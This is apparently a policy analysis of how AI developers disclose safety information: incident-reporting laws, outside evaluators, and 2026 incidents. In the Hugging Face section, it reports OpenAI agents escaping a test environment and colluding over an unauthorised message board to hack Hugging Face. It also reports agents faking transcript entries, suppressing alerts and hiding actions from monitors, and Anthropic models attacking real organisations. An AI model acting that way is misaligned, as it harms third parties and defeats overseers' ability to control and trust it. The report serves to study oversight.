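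Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services, where a new office will administer the law. A report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved a model being used internally, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. The law firm Davis Polk says the office may accept federal reporting rules as an alternative standard.

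Providers of general-purpose AI that poses systemic risk can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and control catastrophic risks. Article 55 of the Act also requires all such providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and places what they submit under the Act's confidentiality rules. The code sets a deadline of two to 15 days for the first report, depending on the harm.

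### Why obeying the law proves little

Suppose that without a law, 90 per cent of trustworthy developers and 30 per cent of untrustworthy ones would report a serious incident, and that the two types are equally common. The regulator would hear about 60 per cent of incidents, and each report would raise its estimate of the chance that the sender is trustworthy from 50 to 75 per cent. If a law makes everyone report, the regulator hears about every incident, but a report no longer helps it tell the two types apart. For most regulators the law is still worthwhile, because knowing about incidents is more urgent than judging developers' character.

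A developer can still distinguish itself by doing more than the law requires. Besides disclosing near misses, it could report an incident within hours, before it knows how bad its own part will look or has had time to tidy its account. It could also choose an examiner known to be strict. New York's deadline will leave less room for voluntary early reporting, since a developer covered by both state laws will have to report to New York up to 12 days before its California deadline.

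Confidentiality limits who can learn from such a signal. If a developer voluntarily sends California a candid account of a near miss, officials may think more highly of the developer, but its rivals and customers won't know about the disclosure.

Compulsory disclosure can be informative. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. A penalty for lying makes dishonesty more costly than honesty, which is the kind of cost difference a signal needs. The penalty makes a developer's statement about its model more believable, but reveals little about the developer's motives.

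However, SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which can be too little to deter concealment. If concealing a flaw saves a developer $10 million and the developer has a one in five chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $50 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the savings. Lawsuits and lost customers may make up the difference. Both state laws also let the public report incidents, and SB 53 protects the confidentiality of employees' reports, which should make concealment riskier. But fines for false statements don't deter a developer from writing statements that are true but vague.

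### What companies promised before the law arrived

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* shows how common vagueness is. The December 2025 assessment scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the strictness of the criteria doesn't fully explain the low scores.

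Many frameworks said a company "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, often without making clear who would decide. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Some companies had also weakened their commitments in later versions without explaining why, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the changes were justified. The assessment covers what companies wrote, so a careful company with a badly written framework would score poorly.

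SB 53 makes a large developer liable for breaking its own framework. Careless developers now have a reason to write vague promises, which are almost impossible to break, because breaking a precise one can lead to a fine. Careful developers with cautious lawyers have the same reason. A developer that still makes precise promises is tying its hands in Fearon's sense, which makes its framework a better signal than it would have been before the law.

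Companies can also write one document for the regulator and another for themselves. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. There may be good legal reasons for this, but a reader who wants to know how Anthropic makes decisions has to work out which document governs them.

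An earlier set of promises had no penalties. In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Four indicators covered whether a company shared information with other companies, whether it shared information with governments, whether it had a forum or mechanism for sharing, and whether that mechanism passed on information about risks.

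Across all 30 indicators, the average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored 83 per cent and Apple 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves and that a thief would need in order to copy it. The average there was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

Under this method, companies get credit only for what they say publicly about themselves. A developer that privately warned the government about a dangerous capability and never mentioned it would get no credit, while one that announced a routine meeting might get a point. According to the study, companies may not be free to reveal what they have told a government. Its scores on information sharing therefore measure how well companies document their sharing rather than how much they share. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest overall scores,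 but they are also large companies with the staff to publish a lot.

The study recommends that companies report what they did about each commitment, for instance six months after making it. These reports would have taken the companies little effort and would have shown which commitments had changed anything.

### Government testers

Some government bodies test models themselves. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with two of them, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI's team learned how the system was built before its release and attacked it after.

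The team found two new security flaws. At first it thought the product's other protections would stop an attacker from using the flaws. It then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

The testing was useful, and CAISI, a government team with expertise in both cybersecurity and AI agents, was well placed to do it. But it is weaker as a signal, because OpenAI got skilled testing of a product it was about to sell, which any company would want, and wrote the public account itself. The arrangement would have been riskier for OpenAI if CAISI had been able to publish whatever it found or delay the product.

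### Evaluators from outside government

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what frontier models can do, test their internal models and read the models' written reasoning for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR gave each company a private report, and each company could approve which of its non-public evidence appeared in the published one. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its post about the test.

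METR has also run adversarial tests on the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. According to an entry dated March 2026 in METR's list of publications, one of its staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent a researcher to do similar work at OpenAI.

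OpenAI gave two outside evaluators access to internal code, documents and some technical staff so they could review its AI monitoring system. They were accompanied on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public received only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently reveal what had been redacted. OpenAI later told them that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

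These restrictions have a legitimate purpose. Companies worry that evaluators will pass secrets to rivals, and an evaluator that works with several competing developers is also an attractive target for attackers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that thieves had stolen a key giving access to public models and that attackers had later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

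### A desk and a badge

In September 2026 Amodei proposed giving evaluators a desk in the developer's office, a badge, company computers and permissions similar to those of the staff who assess risk internally, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Evaluators could talk to employees directly and publish their conclusions without the company's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Amodei compared the evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside bank staff.

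Their main job would be to check whether the company follows the safety practices it claims to follow. They would also report incidents and help assess how models are trained, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. Ordinary model tests can't check a company's practices, because a company that ignores its own rules may still produce a model that behaves well in a test. Anthropic committed to the arrangement without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

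On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers; Transluce, which studies how to examine and oversee AI systems; and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability. The table draws on the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and on Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

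| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Code, training data, records of training and saved versions of agreed models | Six people for four months, and OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Saved versions of the model, samples of its behaviour and monitoring records from that run | One run only, and the scope of a second assessment is undecided |
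| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Selected models, test results and safety documents | Six weeks, with a longer study intended for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

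An evaluator's independence also depends on who funds its work. OpenAI will supply the tools and computing power for Apollo's and Transluce's tests. METR reported in August that it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could probably keep operating if it lost any one agreement. Goodfire is a commercial company, and thezvi thinks its part resembles contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which suggests some independence.

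Apollo's work lasts four months and Transluce's first study six weeks, so OpenAI has little need for a right to end the access early. If it dislikes the results, it can decline to arrange another round, and an evaluator hoping for one will know this. A short pilot therefore lacks the binding commitment that, as Quek pointed out, some installment costs need.

### Who chooses the questions?

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves many of the individual researchers and has the final say on much of what they investigate. The magazine isn't a neutral critic, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. But OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed, and thezvi, who is glad the work is happening, also concludes that it falls well short of what Altman promised. None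 of the four assessments is designed mainly to check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

An untrustworthy developer gains much more from controlling the scope of an evaluation than a trustworthy one does. Suppose a developer does ten kinds of safety work and is hiding serious faults in two of them. An evaluator that picks three kinds at random to examine has a 53 per cent chance of finding at least one fault. If the developer picks the three, it can reduce that chance to zero. A developer with nothing to hide has much less reason to care who picks. Inviting evaluators is therefore weak evidence of trustworthiness when the developer chooses what they examine.

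By this standard, METR's first assessment is the most informative of the four. It covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, where problems would be hard to hide, and METR decides what to look for in it. Apollo's agreement, by contrast, limits the researchers to particular claims, models and periods.

Apollo has one advantage over the evaluators in the earlier METR and Redwood pilot. It can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told it, and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Suppose a developer would refuse 80 per cent of the time when the information was damaging and 30 per cent of the time when it was harmless but secret. A reader who thought the two equally likely should raise the chance that it was damaging from 50 to 73 per cent after seeing a refusal. Readers of the earlier pilot could not draw this inference, because the evaluators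 could not point out redactions on their own.

Staff also have to be willing to talk. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the firings were fair, they may make other employees careful about what they tell Apollo. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access after Altman had promised them employee-like access.

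Anthropic has faced the same criticism. In thezvi's view, neither company has fully delivered employee-like access, because even a well-meaning developer has intellectual property to protect and finds full access expensive. METR's review of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, in October and November, was useful scrutiny, but reviewing a document does not give evaluators the ongoing access an employee has.

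### From a voluntary accord to a legal duty

The six companies that signed the White House accord in September also promised outside scrutiny. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI describes this promise as an agreement to "independent assessments of our safety controls" and presents the four November agreements as part of how it would keep it. If those agreements are enough to satisfy the accord, a company can choose its own evaluators and negotiate their access, and another signatory could make the same claim after choosing a more lenient evaluator.

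Anthropic had suggested a remedy for this in its June legislative framework. Developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a system of ratings and assignments would keep them from choosing a lenient evaluator, according to The Decoder. Developers would also publish a risk report at least every six months. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require safety frameworks and published accounts of new models, but not regular reports on a developer's overall risk or regular work with independent evaluators.

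Amodei asked for more in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", which he published on 30 November. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five principles he wants in law:

- Developers would assess risks before they release a frontier model, and also when they begin training one or using it internally. They would have to make serious incidents public.
- A government agency or an approved third party would test and audit developers, and the authorities could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
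- Developers would admit independent evaluators with access close to an employee's.
- They would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the authorities could extend the wait.
- The authorities could also stop training or deployment if a model's safeguards did not match its capabilities.

A legal duty to admit evaluators would address the main weakness of the November agreements, because a developer could no longer end scrutiny by letting its agreement lapse. But if every developer had to grant employee-like access, granting it would no longer signal trustworthiness. Only the evaluators' findings would distinguish one developer from another. Those findings would be more informative than the signal if evaluators were free to choose their questions. Otherwise, regulators would lose the signal and gain little information in return.

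The duty to audit could fail in a similar way. In his comments on the essay, thezvi supports independent audits but doubts that anyone can write rules for a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He adds that large developers already test their models and outside tests are common, so a new law will change little unless a bad result has consequences. But Amodei's proposal would let the authorities block a model, which neither SB 53's reporting duties nor the November agreements allow.

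Anthropic has adopted weaker versions of some of these rules. It is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making the next one more capable. This is shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants for everyone, which is understandable because a developer that waits alone loses ground to its rivals. The 14-day wait also shows roughly how much delay Anthropic is now willing to accept by itself.

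The company has also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. This is probably Anthropic's most expensive action on the list, and a company indifferent to safety would be reluctant to copy it. But companies also delay projects because the engineering isn't ready, and they can later describe the delay as caution. An evaluator with access to the training schedule and internal messages could tell which reason applied here, and outsiders could then give Anthropic the credit it deserved.

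Amodei also wants federal law to let states be stricter in most areas and to leave existing liability intact. A developer that obeyed every reporting rule could still lose a lawsuit if it had failed to take reasonable care. Its own risk reports might then help the people suing it, which would be almost the reverse of a safe harbour. Honest reporting would increase the legal danger for every developer, most of all for one that had described a risk in writing and then ignored it.

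## What followed when AI developers disclosed serious incidents in 2026?

On 16 November 2026, two weeks before Amodei published his five principles, California sued OpenAI over a break-in the previous July, using the company's own reports against it. OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. By the time of the suit, OpenAI had published a good deal about the incident, and Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins by its own models. Both companies revealed facts that outsiders lacked, so their experience gives some indication of whether admitting a failure makes others trust a developer more.

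### Hugging Face went public first

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know which model powered the agent, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

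OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI later published a technical report describing how it learned of its own involvement. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on its research systems. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. It also told OpenAI that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

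OpenAI therefore waited about a day after connecting its agents to the attack, but it had taken much longer to notice what they were doing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June an alert led responders to ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents were taking, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The events that led to the Hugging Face break-in began the next day.

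OpenAI's first announcement (2026) left out these warnings. The company described the test environment as "highly isolated" and said its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity. OpenAI staff gave more of the history at a security conference on 5 August, and the full technical report followed on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the missed warnings.

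OpenAI's report ran to 37 pages but contained little raw evidence. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, compared it with the account that Hugging Face released on 29 July, which included lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's report was almost entirely text and omitted the instructions that researchers had given the agents.

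### Anthropic searches its own records

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. By the next day it had found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that runs some of its tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected.

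In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained passwords and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. It continued the attack even after identifying the target as real. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 systems ran it. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. It had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

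On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident involving Mythos 5, which had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. In this case the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Incident | Who revealed it first | How long the developer waited | What evidence came out | Whether outsiders checked it |
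|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, without knowing whose agents they were | About a day after making the connection, and eight weeks after a team saw early signs | A first account with updates, a conference talk and a 37-page report | METR and Redwood studied the agents' behaviour, and Hugging Face investigated its own systems |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | Anthropic | Six days after finding the cases, and about three months or more after the earliest | A description of each case and the number of runs searched, with a promise to release one transcript | Anthropic was still planning a review by METR on 31 August |
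| Mythos 5 acts without authorisation in a British test | The UK AI Security Institute | The institute reported it, so Anthropic had no choice about disclosure | The institute's report and Anthropic's early analysis | The institute had run the test itself |

### When silence would have failed anyway

Suppose that admitting an incident costs a developer 10 in lawsuits and lost business. If it hides the incident and someone finds out, it loses 20, because the concealment adds another 10. When the chance of discovery is *p*, hiding costs 20*p* on average, so a developer that cares only about itself will admit the incident if *p* is above 0.5.

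A trustworthy developer also cares about the people its confession would warn. If it values that warning at 6, its net loss from confessing is only 4, so it confesses whenever *p*, the chance of discovery, is above 0.2. Both developers confess when *p* is above 0.5 and neither does when it is below 0.2, so a confession distinguishes them only when *p* is between those values.

By 20 July OpenAI was well above this range. Hugging Face had the name of an OpenAI server and had already gone to law enforcement, so silence would probably have lasted only a few days and then made OpenAI look much worse. If a trustworthy developer in that position would have disclosed the incident 98 per cent of the time and an untrustworthy one 90 per cent, the disclosure should raise an observer's estimate that OpenAI was trustworthy only from 50 to 52 per cent. Google's confirmation of an incident in a Gemini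 test is even weaker evidence, because it came after a press report.

Anthropic's disclosure was a stronger signal, since two of its victims had noticed nothing. But the incidents might have come to light anyway. Irregular could have revealed them, the code library's security systems had already removed the malicious software, and OpenAI's announcement had made people more alert to such attacks. Going second also made disclosure less damaging, because Anthropic could compare its incidents with a worse one. Its post lists the differences, including that OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out, while its own had used an open connection. If a trustworthy developer would have disclosed 90 per cent of the time in these circumstances, and an untrustworthy one half the time, the disclosure should raise a 50 per cent estimate that Anthropic is trustworthy to 64 per cent.

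Outsiders can also discover some disclosed facts more easily than others. Hugging Face could trace the attack to OpenAI, but it could not have known that OpenAI's on-call staff had let the test continue on 27 June. Publishing that decision was therefore a better sign of OpenAI's candour than admitting that the agents were its own. Similarly, only Anthropic's transcripts showed that Opus 4.7 had recognised a real target and carried on. OpenAI may still have expected investigators to uncover the June decision. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relayed a Politico story.

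### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine how its agents had behaved. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at the company between 29 July and 16 August. The team interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says METR took no payment, though the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

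OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the reviewers pointed out that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and added 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR estimates that the final collection covers a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board during the incident.

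The extra access prevented at least one mistake. The reviewers had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually one organising many of the others. OpenAI could have ended the review after two days and still claimed that outsiders had looked at the incident. Its decision to provide more data after criticism is better evidence of openness than the original invitation.

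The team found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The review by METR and Redwood also changed the explanation for the attack. In July, OpenAI had said its models broke into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. Fortune (2026) wrote that Hugging Face's technical account supported OpenAI's claim that the models were only trying to complete the test. METR and Redwood found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would check whether they had obtained the answers legitimately. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

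Hugging Face's records could show what the agents did to its servers, but only OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning. In a summary published on the same day as the review, OpenAI called the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident and said that most agents already had the correct answer but thought it was not enough.

OpenAI set the limits of the review. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and excluded the agents' later takeover of some of OpenAI's systems. The reviewers also could not assess its safeguards, its handling of the incident or how training had produced the behaviour. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, so they could not confirm its account of the missed warnings.

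The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation should trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and consider whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR says this could take weeks or months. Fortune (2026) noted that much of the commentary on the reports was about why the reviewers had only six days and such a narrow subject.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published review, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where noted. Readers cannot verify this, but the earlier reviewers of OpenAI's monitoring system could not give them as much assurance.

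A less obvious weakness was the team's reliance on AI. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Its analysis contained errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. METR didn't catch the model lying but could not rule that out. About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents had faked, though the ones METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. The reviewers could not question the model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

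METR says it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future. This concern affected some drafting and redaction decisions, it says, but it stands by its conclusions. METR's praise for OpenAI, which it called "very forthcoming", therefore deserves less weight than its findings.

### From the breach to the courtroom

The official response began when Hugging Face reported the incident to law enforcement, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. After OpenAI's announcement, 15 states demanded transparency and accountability from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened an investigation by early September. He had helped clear OpenAI's corporate restructuring the year before, under an agreement that included security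 commitments, so he had some responsibility for the company's conduct before any agent escaped.

His office served OpenAI with a subpoena in October and sued in November. In the complaint, it accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and that no court has ruled on the claims. The state also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face break-in.

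Much of California's case against OpenAI comes from the company's own disclosures, which NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports were among the state's sources. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites an early October report in which OpenAI said that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites OpenAI research published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

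The state calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's own report details the warnings the company missed in May, June and early July, and those warnings would support the state's claim.

Bonta says in the complaint that OpenAI reported to his office more than 80 cases in which its agents escaped its control during tests. NPR reports that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", in a statement quoted in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK points out that these were losses of control reported by OpenAI, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, although Bonta's wording makes them sound similar to the Hugging Face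 attack.

The gap between the public and private figures weakens OpenAI's claim of transparency. The company told the Associated Press that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, while Bonta says in his complaint that OpenAI's lack of transparency has hidden the true extent of the danger. OpenAI published far more than managing the Hugging Face story required, but it still chose which incidents to make public.

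The lawsuit cannot be attributed to OpenAI's candour, because the victim had already made the attack public and California would probably have investigated whoever was responsible. OpenAI's disclosures had a clearer effect on the complaint's contents, especially the claims about disabled monitoring and the number of incidents. At least eight other states were suing OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT has done to its users, so those cases did not result from the breach.

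The fines California wants are small if the court counts each incident as one violation. At $2,500 per violation for each defendant, 80 incidents would cost the two OpenAI organisations named in the suit $400,000 in total. The court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Those orders could cost much more than the fines.

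Other developers may now expect that a candid report will help someone sue them. In the earlier example, suppose a hidden incident has a one in four chance of becoming public. A trustworthy developer loses 5 on average by hiding it and 4 by disclosing it, so it discloses it. If the risk of a lawsuit increases the loss caused by a public incident from 10 to 14, the same developer loses 6 on average by hiding it and 8 by disclosing it, so it stays silent.

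California also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation, and courts could increase the penalties for concealment too. If the extra penalty for hiding an incident rose from 10 to 20, hiding would bring an average loss of 8.5 and the developer would confess again. The suit's effect on disclosure may therefore depend on whether the court punishes the failures or the attempts to hide them more harshly. Immunity like that given to pilots would be hard to justify to the victims of a break-in.

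### Did candour earn anyone's trust?

There is no good evidence that either company's disclosures increased trust. No poll or customer survey links the two, and the public reactions of rivals, victims and officials are ambiguous at best.

Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing its report, but praise is easy to give, and in the same post Anthropic explained why its own incidents were less alarming. Its use of the information matters more. OpenAI's announcement prompted the search that uncovered Anthropic's three break-ins, and two organisations learned that someone had been inside their systems. Anthropic later used details of the Hugging Face attack to build simulations for testing its models. It also asked outside testers to check that a test is solvable before running it, since agents given impossible tasks tend to look for other ways to complete them. These responses improved safety,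 but they did not require Anthropic to trust OpenAI.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration and said he believed it had no malicious intent. His reaction is some evidence of trust, because his company had more reason than most to be angry. But Hugging Face was also working with OpenAI to repair the damage, and had received special access to OpenAI's models to improve its own defences, which may have made him less willing to criticise OpenAI. He could also believe that OpenAI meant no harm without trusting it to prevent another attack.

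California, by contrast, investigated OpenAI despite the company's report of 26 August. The state's complaint uses OpenAI's later publications as evidence of danger and gives the company little credit for them. California has not named Anthropic as a defendant in this suit, although Anthropic's models broke into more than one organisation. It may have helped that Anthropic found its incidents itself, but they also involved only six test runs, compared with about 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face.

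OpenAI may have lost less trust by disclosing the breach than if it had said nothing and Hugging Face had exposed it a week later. Its report showed that the company had been careless, but also that it was willing to admit this. These reactions can't show whether disclosure helped, because that would require knowing how regulators and customers treated a similar developer that hid a similar breach and got caught.

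## Which AI developers gain from sharing, and which lose?

A developer's losses from sharing safety information depend on what the information reveals and on the developer's position in the market. A description of a broken safeguard is most useful to criminals, while a record of how managers handled warnings is most useful to someone suing the company. The same test result can also be much more useful to a rival if it comes from the leading company.

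### Four risks

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considers what the British and American government institutes that test AI models should tell their counterparts abroad. Thurnherr's answer depends on whether the information contains a company's secrets, and on whether a leak would help someone build a stronger model or misuse one. Thurnherr would have the institutes share evaluation standards and incident definitions by default, and decide case by case about detailed test methods and about results for models already on sale. They would not share access to unreleased models, or those models' test results, through the international network, though an institute might still share them with a trusted ally.

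The table below applies similar questions to a developer. Its ratings for rivals and attackers are based mainly on Thurnherr and on *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, which covers models that companies use for their own research. The ratings for liability and lost business are mostly judgements.

| Information | Helps rivals build stronger models | Helps attackers | Legal liability | Lost sales or investment |
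|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation standards and incident definitions | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Methods of alignment training | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Details of safeguards | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Detailed methods for testing dangerous abilities | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Test results before release | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Test results after release | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
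| Share of computing power used for internal research | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Internal rules and oversight | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Incident reports | Low | Medium | High | High |

Test methods meant to find dangers could also help criminals. Testers who want to know whether a model could help make a weapon have to get its best performance out of it, and a criminal could use the same technique. Figures on computing power are of little use to criminals, but competitors that see a developer move most of its chips to internal research may feel they have to speed up too. The paper on internal deployments suggests publishing only a rough summary of these figures or giving them to regulators in confidence.

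Internal rules contain few technical secrets, but they can show a court that a company was careless. Pressure to publish them may discourage companies from examining their own practices, as pressure to publish safety tests can. The paper also warns that a developer that learns of a competitor's weaker rules may use them as an excuse to leave its own unchanged.

Oversight records are also much more damaging to a company that ignored its own rules than to a careful one. They should therefore be better evidence of whether a developer can be trusted than its capability results, and they give less away to competitors. One of the paper's four priorities for disclosure is the proportion of changes to a developer's training process that a human expert reviews. This figure is easy to report, and an evaluator with access to the records could check it.

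### Leaders, followers and other differences

When a leader publishes its capability results, followers learn what is achievable, but the leader may learn nothing new from a follower's results. This claim rests on reasoning, but there is some experimental evidence on how people behave when they fall behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people raced for at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also earned more right away, but it raised the risk of a setback if the player won or tied.

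Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead. If companies react the same way, a leader that announces a large advance could make its followers less careful. But this finding came from exploratory analysis. The experiment was designed to test whether the size of the risk, or players' attitudes to risk, explained their choices, and the data supported neither explanation. In the fullest version of the exploratory analysis, a lead significantly reduced unsafe choices only when the analysis also accounted for each player's opening move (p = 0.048, compared with 0.113 without it).

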